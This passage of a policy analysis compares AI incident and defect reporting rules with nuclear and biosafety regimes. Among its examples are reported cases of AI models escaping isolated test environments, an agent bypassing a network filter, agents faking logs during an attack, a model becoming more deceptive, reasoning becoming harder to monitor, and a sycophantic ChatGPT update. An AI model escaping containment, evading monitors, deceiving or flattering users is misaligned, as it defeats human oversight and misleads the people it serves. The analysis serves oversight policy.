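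The European Commission can demand information without waiting for an incident report. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the Commission's first formal requests to 29 August. Some of those requests concerned the safety and security of models.

### The rules side by side

| Regime | What can trigger a report without injury or damage | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Penalty for not reporting |
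|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plant events | Lost safety function, degraded barrier, breach of technical specifications | Call within 1, 4 or 8 hours for some events; written report within 60 days | NRC | NRC publishes reports, except sensitive security details | Fines |
| Select agents | Theft, loss, escape past the primary barrier, occupational exposure | Immediately, with a form within 7 days | CDC or APHIS; also law enforcement for theft or loss | Exempt from federal disclosure law; yearly totals | Fines; suspension or loss of registration |
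| California, SB 53 | A model's deception of its developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | Exempt from public-records law; yearly totals | Up to $1 million, for large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent risks | Exempt from public-records law; yearly totals from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, for large developers only |
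| EU AI Act and code | No clear trigger | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | Confidential | Up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Three disclosures from 2026

In July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments that should have been isolated, in incidents dating back to April. A misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models entered the production systems of three organisations through weak passwords or connections that required no login. According to Hardwareluxx, Anthropic found the incidents in a review of more than 140,000 evaluation runs, apparently prompted by the Hugging Face attack. The Commission considered the voluntary accounts from Anthropic and OpenAI insufficient and asked both companies for more information.

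Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's incidents either, and whether the EU rules did depends on the unresolved question about testing. The closest precedent is Dugway, where staff shipped live anthrax because they believed it was dead. The select-agent rules would have required immediate notice of an escape past the primary barrier. But the misconfiguration existed before any model used it. A nuclear plant that found a comparable gap in its security would have had to log it, or call the NRC within eight hours if it had not covered the gap in time.

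In September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter meant to restrict its network access. Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that this happened on 20 September and that the agent had queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and published an account within days.

California's SB 53 probably did not require a report of the incident. The law's exclusion for evaluations would not apply to a training run, but an agent can get around a filter without deceiving anyone, and a single query to a chatbot hardly demonstrates catastrophic risk. The query doesn't obviously fit the EU's list of harms either. The incident most resembles the centrifuge tube that cracks and leaks onto the laboratory floor. The laboratory must report that leak even if the room contains it, and OpenAI's agent got further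 than the leak because it reached a service outside the company.

OpenAI also reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Developers can read the steps that a model writes out as it works on a problem, or have software read them, to look for signs of deception. If those steps become less informative, the safeguard is weaker even without an incident. OpenAI made the decline public in its own report, but neither the California law nor the EU Act treats such a decline as an incident. A gradual decline also has no obvious discovery date from which to count a reporting deadline. California requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, which may reveal some of this information.

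The closest nuclear criterion is a major loss of the ability to assess an emergency, which requires a call within eight hours. However, a plant's operator knows which instruments the plant is supposed to have, and "major" would be hard to apply to a partial decline in a developer's ability to read its model's reasoning. The Department of Energy's procedure for a possible error in a safety analysis may fit better, because it begins when someone has a reasonable doubt. Under a similar procedure, a developer that had assumed it could read its model's reasoning would have to tell its overseer that the assumption might no longer hold.

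This gap undermines the only trigger in the state laws that doesn't require harm, which is serious deception by a model. A developer can report only the deception it detects, and reading the model's reasoning is one way to detect it. The laws don't require the developer to report a decline in its ability to detect deception.

### Research on borrowing from other industries

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and identifies seven design choices, including how far a risk must have materialised before someone reports it. California's SB 53 requires actual harm for three of its four kinds of incident, while the NRC and the Federal Select Agent Program require reports much earlier. Wei and Heim also discuss how voluntary channels can work alongside mandatory thresholds. SB 53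 encourages voluntary reports of critical safety incidents involving less powerful models, but it doesn't mention near misses.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with Kevin Wei and a group led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment, considers how California should implement SB 53. The report describes the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. It says the state will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and it lists how to sort incident reports among the choices California must make early. In 2026, the state's emergency office did not consider the Hugging Face attack reportable, which supports the concern that the government may not receive enough information. However, evidence from other industries can't establish that earlier reports would make AI safer, and the AI laws are too new to have much of a record.

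### Where the comparison may mislead

The NRC has already decided which functions a plant's equipment must perform. An AI rule could at most use each developer's declared safeguards as its reference point, and these differ between companies. If a rule copied the words "degraded barrier", each developer would decide what they meant. This is a good reason not to borrow criteria such as the "unanalysed condition", which even nuclear engineers dispute. It is a much weaker reason to reject factual triggers, such as the theft of weights or a model's escape from an isolated environment.

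Developers might also file more reports than anyone could read if every defeated safeguard counted as a failed barrier. Testers defeat AI safeguards on purpose, and some users try to do so every day. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". A partial solution would be to let developers log minor failures instead of reporting each one, as nuclear plants do with minor security weaknesses. An AI rule could also exempt results that an evaluation was designed to produce. The rule would still cover Anthropic's case, because the evaluations were not supposed to reach other organisations' systems.

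Nuclear reports are useful partly because many plants have the same pumps and relays. AI companies might learn less from each other's reports, because only a few companies train frontier models and they keep much of their work secret. But they use similar methods to isolate and test their models. Anthropic apparently searched its records because of what had happened at OpenAI, and it found three breaches of its own. This is only one case, but it is direct evidence that disclosure by one AI company can expose a fault at another. The cavity at Davis-Besse was found in a similar way, after reports of cracked nozzles at other plants.

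Unlike a faulty valve, an AI model may also hide what it has done. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their logs, so a developer could report in good faith that it had no incidents and be wrong. A reporting duty that begins only when the developer discovers an incident cannot solve this problem. Outsiders can help. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI understood it, much as a private company found the live spores from Dugway. California and New York both let members of the public report incidents, but neither state requires its office to review those reports.

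Finally, the NRC has inspectors at its plants and engineers who screen every event report, while an emergency-management office may have nobody who understands how developers train models. The chairs who led drafting of the European code's safety chapter supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 staff and urged it to recruit differently. Without expert staff, officials could receive early reports and learn little from them. The select-agent programme, for example, overlooked 11 failures to kill pathogens even though they were in its own database. New York can charge large developers, so its office at least has a way to pay for expertise.

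## Whether frontier AI has anything like a design basis

An engineer can call a generator degraded because someone has already specified that it must start on demand, carry a stated load and stay available except for short repairs. Without such a reference state, "degraded" means little more than that the equipment works less well than someone would like. AI developers have begun to write documents that could define a reference state for their safeguards, but these documents cover some parts of that state much better than others.

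### What the nuclear reference contains

A nuclear plant's reference has five parts: a list of analysed accidents, the equipment the operator relies on to prevent or limit them, measurable limits for that equipment, how long the plant may run without it, and a regulator's approval of the other four. In the invented plant, loss of grid power is on the list, and the safety analysis "credits" the two generators, meaning its conclusion depends on them working.

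The other parts of a design basis depend on its list of events. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, explains that the choice of "design basis events" determines which equipment needs the strictest quality controls and what that equipment must be able to do. Yet the NRC's general definitions use the term without defining it. Engineers have instead taken their list from a chapter of an NRC review manual that suits large water-cooled reactors, and the agency now says this list can have "limited applicability" to other designs.

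The proposal would define a design basis event by how often it is likely to happen. An initiating event, such as a broken pipe, would qualify if its frequency was at or above a "determinate, data-backed threshold" that the NRC accepts as safe enough. A rarer event would be "beyond design basis" if it was still credible, or if a regulation specifically required plants to consider it. The NRC would put the thresholds in guidance, where it can change them more easily.

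The category affects how cautious the analysis must be. According to the NRC's public meeting slides, *Executive Order 14300* (2026), applicants would analyse design basis events by traditional conservative methods. For events beyond the design basis, they could make realistic assumptions, including that all equipment works unless the event disables it. They would not have to address events too rare to be credible unless a regulation required it.

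Starting 180 days after the final rule takes effect, the definitions would apply to every application under the NRC's two older licensing frameworks, not just applications for new types of reactor. Existing plants could choose to adopt them. The definitions could indirectly affect event reports, because a plant that credits less equipment has fewer failures that could count as a lost safety function. In August the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026.

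Even the nuclear industry therefore has to build a new list of events when the technology changes. The NRC's guide for doing so, *Technology-Inclusive Identification of Licensing Events for Commercial Nuclear Plants*, covers how to identify initiating events and the sequences that could follow them in any kind of reactor. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* quotes the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the NRC does not want to "force fit new technologies" into unsuitable frameworks, a concern that also applies to borrowing nuclear rules for AI.

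### The same parts at OpenAI

OpenAI has adopted some of the nuclear industry's vocabulary. Its statement of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks). Ideally, it said, this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for nuclear power. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve examples of such policies, and other developers may set out their safeguards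 differently.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains the nearest thing to an accident list. The company tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It chose them because the risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But a category such as "cybersecurity" is much broader than an analysed accident. A nuclear analysis starts with a particular pipe breaking and follows what each system does next. An equivalent for AI might start with an agent finding a flaw in the one service that connects its test environment to the internet.

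The framework also named areas that OpenAI did not yet track because it was still working out how they could cause harm. One was "Undermining Safeguards", which seems to include the faked activity logs in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI's documents come closest to a nuclear design basis in naming the safeguards the company relies on. Its safety cases for training are supposed to cover three: training the model to behave as intended, containing it in an isolated environment, and monitoring what it does. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI explained that it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own alignment and system-level controls after deployment. A regulator could use this kind of statement to work out which failures matter at each stage. For example, a gap in isolation during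 training would be more serious than a similar gap in a safeguard that the safety case does not rely on.

Measurable limits are harder to find. The 2025 framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm once a model reaches a "High" level of capability. The developer must judge what is sufficient, much as nuclear licensees must judge what is "significant". The capability level is a limit on the model and does not specify how well a filter must work.

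OpenAI has since proposed shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but perplexity is also a measurement of the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures and that OpenAI's chief scientist accepts they are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI also wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether developers can still monitor the model, which is more useful for a reporting rule.

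OpenAI has at least one time limit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that when an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This resembles the invented plant's three-day limit for a broken generator, but it applies to an unresolved alarm rather than broken equipment. A closer equivalent would limit how long training may continue when the monitor itself is not working.

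OpenAI relies mainly on its own people to approve training runs. The Chinese journalist 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that a member of another team must write a "dissent report" looking for flaws in the safety case. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review it, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI also plans to give internal oversight bodies access to the safety cases. These are serious checks, but everyone with a veto works for OpenAI, which wants to train the model.

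Outsiders have begun to examine the safeguards too. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, according to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The assessors can inspect some internal systems and records, but OpenAI can ask at least one of them to redact confidential information from its reports. An assessor can show that a claim is wrong but, unlike the NRC, cannot refuse a licence.

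### Reporting against a developer's own claims

The case for a reporting duty does not require all five parts. If a developer argues that a model is safe to deploy because a filter blocks certain requests and a monitor catches what the filter misses, it has made a claim about each safeguard. A rule could require developers to list such claims and report any that turn out to be false. California already requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so requiring them to report departures would be a fairly small addition.

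OpenAI's guidelines contain an internal rule close to this trigger. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company is supposed to have a plan ready to pause all affected training runs. It must therefore already be able to recognise the event a regulator would want to hear about. However, The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to a filter on a deployed product.

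A developer could also compare a model with its predecessor. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was more deceptive in tests than GPT-6 Astra, as thezvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. This comparison doesn't require a list of accidents or a theory of how much deception is acceptable. But it can't detect a weakness that both models share, and a series of small declines from one model to the next might never trigger a report.

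### Objections to the comparison

Frontier AI has no agreed accident list, which is a problem, though no list is ever complete. The NRC added requirements for a total loss of alternating-current power, and for a reactor that fails to shut down when it should, after studies and operating experience revealed risks outside the original list. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly describes "novel failures not captured in our existing pre-deployment evaluations", which OpenAI found after giving some staff a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. Reporting such unexpected failures would be one way to build the list.

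The lack of failure rates is harder to overcome. Nuclear analysts can estimate how often a pump fails because many similar pumps have run for years, and their risk models depend on these estimates. An AI safeguard may face people who look for its weaknesses and share what they find, so last month's failure rate may not predict next month's. OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of its isolated environments. If they fail, that is useful evidence that the environments can contain models, but only those about as capable as the ones tested.

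Some safeguards can still be tested far more often than a generator. Suppose a developer sends its filter 500 known harmful requests every day, and the filter normally misses 1 per cent, or about five. Fifty misses would clearly indicate a fault. Ten would be weaker evidence, because a sound filter would miss ten or more on about 3 per cent of days by chance. Daily tests can therefore detect a large decline quickly, provided the test requests resemble those real users send.

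AI safeguards may also fail together. A filter and a monitor built from the same model could both misread the same disguised request. The monitor could also be less effective if the model being monitored left its intentions out of its written reasoning. OpenAI describes its layers of protection as defence in depth, but the number of layers is weak evidence of safety unless someone has checked whether they could fail for the same reason. The risk of shared failure is a good reason to require reports of common causes, as the NRC does, but a weaker reason to have no reference at all.

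Frequent model changes are another difficulty. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and a safety case written for one model may not hold for the next. The frameworks change as well. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules, and the company says in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that it will update that document as its processes and legal duties change.

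Nuclear plants change too, but a rule limits what the operator can alter without approval. The operator must seek a licence amendment if, for example, a change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident or the likelihood that important equipment malfunctions. An AI developer could keep a dated record of its safeguard claims and explain every change to them. Without such a record, a developer whose safeguard fell short of a claim could lower the claim and avoid reporting the shortfall.

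The strongest objection is probably that, if developers have to report only when they fall short of their own claims, the safest legal strategy is to claim very little. A careful company that promises a 1 per cent miss rate would file more reports than a careless one that promises nothing. The NRC largely avoids this problem because it does not license a plant whose operator promises too little.

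Common minimum standards would help, and developers have said they want some. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI's call for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027, according to thezvi. A body run by developers might set the baselines low. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), written on OpenAI's behalf, says the company wants mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. If such requirements included a minimum performance for each type of safeguard, a developer could not avoid the reporting duty by being vague about its safeguards.

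### A filter that missed 10 per cent

In a hypothetical example, a developer's safety case states that its misuse filter misses 1 per cent of harmful requests. Users send 2,000 such requests a day. The developer discovers that a faulty update made the filter miss 10 per cent for 12 days. Of the 24,000 harmful requests sent in that time, 2,400 got through, compared with the 240 expected from the safety case.

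A document-based test compares the result with the safety case. Ten per cent is more than 1 per cent, so the developer must report.

A lost-function test asks whether the fault could have stopped the safeguards from doing their job. The answer depends on how someone has defined the job. If it is to block most harmful requests, the filter still did so, because it stopped 90 per cent. If the job is to stop a determined person from getting dangerous help, the filter did much worse. Suppose each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of getting through. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

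1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through is about 10 per cent if the filter misses 1 per cent of requests, and about 65 per cent if it misses 10 per cent. These figures treat attempts as independent, but people learn from each refusal, so the true figures could be higher. A developer could still argue that the safety function was performed if a separate monitor reviewed the conversations and blocked users before they got enough help. The nuclear exemption for redundant equipment would support that argument only if the filter and the monitor counted as parts of the same system.

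Under a common-cause test, a developer must report when one fault disables safeguards that were supposed to be independent. If the update affected only the filter, this test requires no report. If the monitor used the same faulty software, the developer must report even if the model itself refused most of the requests. One of the NRC's common-cause criteria excludes dependencies that follow naturally from an approved design. That exclusion would not apply here, even if the two safeguards had always shared the software by design, because no regulator has approved the design.

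The tests disagree more clearly when the details change.

| What the developer finds | Document-based test | Lost-function test | Common-cause test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter missed 10 per cent, but a separate monitor worked | Report | Probably no report | No report |
| The filter missed 1.2 per cent | Report | No report | No report |
| One update weakened the filter and the monitor, but the model still refused most requests | Report | Arguable | Report |
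| The filter missed 10 per cent, but the safety case had allowed 15 per cent | No report | Probably no report if the monitor worked | No report |
| The filter missed 1 per cent, but the misses included every request about one pathogen | No report | Probably report | No report |

A miss rate of 1.2 per cent would add only 48 missed requests in 12 days, the kind of minor departure that led the NRC to delete its design-basis criterion. The developer could avoid reporting such departures by writing down both the 1 per cent miss rate it expects and the highest rate at which it would still consider deployment acceptable, say 4 per cent. It could also set a two-day limit for repairs. A miss rate of 10 per cent for 12 days would then be reportable, and 1.2 per cent would not.

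Justifying the 4 per cent would require an estimate of what people could do with the help they got, and AI has no equivalent of the nuclear risk models for making one. A regulator might have to start with a rough figure and revise it as reports came in, but the limit would at least exist before the filter failed.

### When the analysis itself may be wrong

The filter performed exactly as claimed, but the claim used an average that concealed a complete failure against a single pathogen. Any test based on a promised figure can miss this kind of failure. The developer should report that its safety case relied on the wrong measure.

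The Department of Energy's procedure for a possible error in a safety analysis would suit this situation. OpenAI did something similar with its long-running model, restoring limited access only after strengthening its monitoring. Under the Department's procedure, OpenAI would also have had to notify an overseer while still investigating.

A duty to report every doubt would be unworkable, but developers could be required to report a doubt that leads them to pause a run, withdraw a model or restrict access. Each of these actions is a definite event with a date, though the rule would give developers a reason not to pause. To reduce that incentive, the duty could also apply when an internal reviewer or outside assessor concludes in writing that a claim in the safety case no longer holds.

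OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, one of its four assessors, suggests how this could work. Apollo will test four specific claims, including that OpenAI could detect reasoning in which a model planned to subvert the company's controls. If Apollo found that claim to be false, the finding would be dated and come from outside the company. Apollo's team is due to work inside OpenAI for four months, so if the reporting deadline ran from the date of the finding, a regulator could learn of it well before the report was published.

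## Defect notices for foundation model providers

If Apollo found that one of OpenAI's safety claims was false, businesses that buy access to OpenAI's general-purpose models and build products on them would also have reason to want to know. Part 21 requires a supplier of nuclear parts to report a hazardous defect it finds after delivery, or to warn its purchasers if it cannot judge the hazard. Some provisions of the EU AI Act come close to this, but none expressly requires a foundation model provider to send such a warning.

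### The supplier rule, element by element

The terms in eCFR's *§ 21.3 Definitions* mostly refer to nuclear plants and their licences, so a rule for AI would need substitutes.

| Part 21 term | Possible equivalent for a model |
|---|---|
| Basic component | A safeguard that protects the public, or a model on which a customer's critical product depends |
| Deviation | A departure from what the provider promised in a contract, its documentation or a safety case |
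| Substantial safety hazard | A major loss of protection against serious harm, at one customer or across all of them |
| Responsible officer | An executive with authority to release or withdraw the model |
| Purchaser | A business that builds on the model, including one that buys it through a cloud company |
| Dedicating entity | A deployer that approves a general model for a critical use |

The two kinds of basic component need different treatment. A misuse filter protects the public whatever the customer is building, so the provider can evaluate a fault in it without knowing the customer's business. The model's accuracy affects safety only for some customers. An advertising agency, for example, can tolerate a garbled answer that would be dangerous in a program that writes pharmacy labels.

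A deviation requires a written promise, and a model's buyer may not have one. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gives the example of a developer that offers its model "as is" and holds downstream developers accountable for using it responsibly. Almost nothing could count as a deviation on those terms. Part 21 partly avoids this problem by also counting threats to a plant's safety limits as defects. For AI, a regulator or deployer would first have to set such limits.

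Part 21 measures a substantial hazard by the loss of protection at "any facility or activity". That test suits a relay in one plant better than a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users, where a fault might harm many people while raising each person's risk only slightly. A rule for models would have to let providers add up the risk across customers.

The responsible officer is the easiest element to transfer to AI companies. They already have executives who decide whether to release a model, and a personal duty to report defects would give their staff a specific person to tell.

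### When a deployer chooses a critical use

Under Part 21, whoever "dedicates" an ordinary commercial part for safety use takes on the duty to report its defects. The EU's AI Act shifts responsibility in a similar way. According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

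The original provider must then cooperate with the new one, including by telling it about "known limitations and failure modes". The original provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The Act also sets no deadline for the original provider to disclose a failure mode it discovers later.

It can be hard to tell when responsibility has shifted. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems are harder to identify than those of other systems. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) finds that it is "not always clear" who must comply when a customer modifies the model itself.

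Dedication also works only if someone can verify the properties that the product's safety function depends on. A deployer can test how accurately a model reads prescriptions, but it probably can't establish from outside that the model will resist every attempt to misuse it, so responsibility for that should stay with the provider. If the provider later updates the model, the deployer will be using a different product from the one it tested.

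### What European law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers of general-purpose models, apart from some open-source ones, must keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build on the models. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Prighter's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents, beginning with the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses and release date. None of these items covers how often the model may fail.

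Providers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to answer customers' requests for necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances (Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces the text). This helps customers who already suspect a problem, but others will not know to ask. A provider might also fix a month-long fault before it next updated its documentation.

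The European Commission's *Article 20* contains the nearest European equivalent to a defect notice. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the EU AI Act must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also tell the authorities. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 20* lists starting dates of 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The duty falls on the company that provides the finished system, and that company may not know about a fault in the underlying model.

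Contracts could close this gap. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of a model used in it must agree in writing on the information and assistance the supplier will give. The Act also lets the AI Office recommend voluntary terms for contracts with suppliers of components and services. Those terms could include a clause requiring notice of later defects, much as buyers use purchase orders to pass Part 21 requirements down the supply chain.

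### Reports from outsiders

Most proposals for disclosing AI flaws concern reports to providers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) observed that no mechanism existed for passing reports of harm on to a model's provider, even when users had complained to the company whose application they used. Such channels now exist, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them and found that recipients do not share reports with other groups by default. It also found little evidence that developers tell competitors about flaws, even those the competitors' models could plausibly share.

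One reporting tool lets a researcher fill in one form and send it to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. Its designers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But using the tool is voluntary, and it does not format reports for regulators. Its designers left the handling of flaws that spread through the AI supply chain to future work. The tool also does not address faults that a provider finds itself and does not disclose.

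One option in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) comes closer to a supplier's duty. It would require upstream developers to share information about a model's capabilities and limitations with the companies that modify it.

A provider can also respond to a report by narrowing the uses it claims its model supports. In a public trial of flaw reporting described in *To Err is AI* (2024), the developers of the open model OLMo updated its documentation to exclude legal advice, a use that had led to recorded incidents elsewhere. This is sensible for future users, but under Part 21, a relay delivered with a defect would still count as defective if the supplier later rewrote its catalogue.

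### A flattering update to ChatGPT

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that such behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

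Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, its other test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI launched the update without proactively announcing it. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

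On 29 April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted on X that free users had the old version back and paying users would get it later that day (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone*, 2025). OpenAI also published a short explanation, which the blogger Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". He much preferred the full account of 2 May, which he compared to a good report on a service outage.

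A deadline copied from Part 21 would not have made OpenAI report sooner, since its full account came a week after the rollout and Part 21 allows 60 days for the evaluation alone. A related NRC rule might have caught the problem earlier. It requires companies building nuclear plants to report a significant breakdown in quality assurance that could have produced a defect, "whether or not" it did, according to the eCFR. But OpenAI could have argued that its quality assurance had not broken down, because it had followed its process and the process had a gap.

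### Three bugs in Claude

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) explains them in detail:

- From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16 per cent in the worst hour on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic spread its traffic.
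- From 25 August, a misconfiguration sometimes inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into computer code.
- In late August, new code exposed a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip. The most likely next word could then disappear from the model's options.

The compiler fault was a latent condition that a workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden. Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem. The company reported the fault to the compiler's developers and published a technical description, which could help other users of the compiler. Part 21 expects something similar of a plant that finds a defect in a purchased part.

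Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from normal variation. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations.

On 9 September, 35 days after the routing bug began, Anthropic's status page described it as resolved (Anthropic, *Model output quality*, 2025). Anthropic later reported that it deployed the fix on 4 September but did not complete the rollout on its own platform until 16 September. Some customers may therefore still have had the fault when they read that it was resolved. The status page also listed only Anthropic's own services, so customers who used Claude through Amazon Bedrock could not learn from it that up to 0.18 per cent of their Sonnet 4 requests had gone to the wrong servers.

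The table compares the two companies' full accounts with some of the information that eCFR's *§ 21.21 Notification of failure to comply or existence of a defect* requires in a written report. The rule requires this information only to the extent that the supplier knows it.

| Required content | OpenAI, 2 May 2025 | Anthropic, 17 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the defect | Yes | Yes |
| Hazard it could create | In general terms | No, only lower quality |
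| Date the company learned of it | Yes, to the day | Partly |
| Number and location of affected items | No count of users | Rates by platform for the routing bug only |
| Corrective action and time taken | Yes | Yes |
| Who is responsible for the correction | Only "we" | Only "we" |
| Advice to purchasers | None on earlier answers | None on earlier answers |

The most important omission is advice to users. Anthropic calculated that about 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during the routing bug had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. It could evidently link the fault to particular users, so it could perhaps have told them which answers to check, whereas a relay manufacturer can at best identify the plants that have the defective part.

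### Claude Code and Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic published a more usable notice, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, on 23 April 2026. It covers three changes that made Claude Code worse at various times between 4 March and 20 April. Anthropic named the affected products and models, gave software version numbers for the fixes, and said that customers who used its models directly through its programming interface were not affected. But it published the notice only after it had fixed all the problems.

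Anthropic made one of the changes deliberately, reducing the model's default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster, and had explained this to users in the product. Unlike the maker of a relay already installed in a plant, the provider of a hosted model can change it at any time. A defect rule would have to compare the model with what the provider had promised as of a specific date, or treat each announced change as a new delivery.

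The Fable 5 case is a better test of what counts as a substantial hazard. Schenck (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back, and that's no fairy tale*, describes Fable 5 as a locked-down version of Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone, according to Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?*

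Anthropic believed the government knew of a way to bypass the model's safeguards. It said a demonstration had found only a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a bypass. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a narrow finding.

Under Part 21, Anthropic would have made its own evaluation first, and would not have had to warn anyone if it found no substantial hazard. Such a finding would have avoided an abrupt withdrawal, but left the public exposed if it was wrong. An interim report would be a better first step when the company and the government disagree, because it would give officials the evidence while the evaluation continued.

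Anthropic restored access on 1 July with a new filter, which it warned might block some legitimate coding tasks (IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*). One group of testers reported much lower coding scores, though nobody has independently verified them. Fixing a safeguard can therefore create new problems for customers, who need to be told about those too.

### Difficulties for a notice rule

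AI models make some mistakes even when they are working normally, so a single bad answer is not evidence of a defect. Suppose a model normally gets 5 per cent of test questions wrong, and a routing bug affects 0.8 per cent of requests and makes the answers to half of those requests wrong. The error rate rises to about 5.4 per cent. The provider would need roughly 12,000 test questions for that increase to be twice the usual random variation.

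Defects in foundation models are hard to find, but not all are hard to define. Once Anthropic knew that requests had gone to the wrong servers, it needed no statistics to establish that the system had departed from its design. Sycophancy is harder to define because people can disagree about when politeness becomes flattery. A notice rule could start with clear faults in software and safeguards, and require reports of changed behaviour only when a provider withdraws an update or misses a stated limit.

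A defect in a hosted model can reach every customer at once. OpenAI had about 500 million weekly users when it withdrew a GPT-4o update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The provider can also repair a hosted model for everyone, whereas a valve manufacturer has to wait for each plant to act. Customers would learn to ignore constant notices about small faults, so providers could log those faults instead, as nuclear plants log minor security weaknesses.

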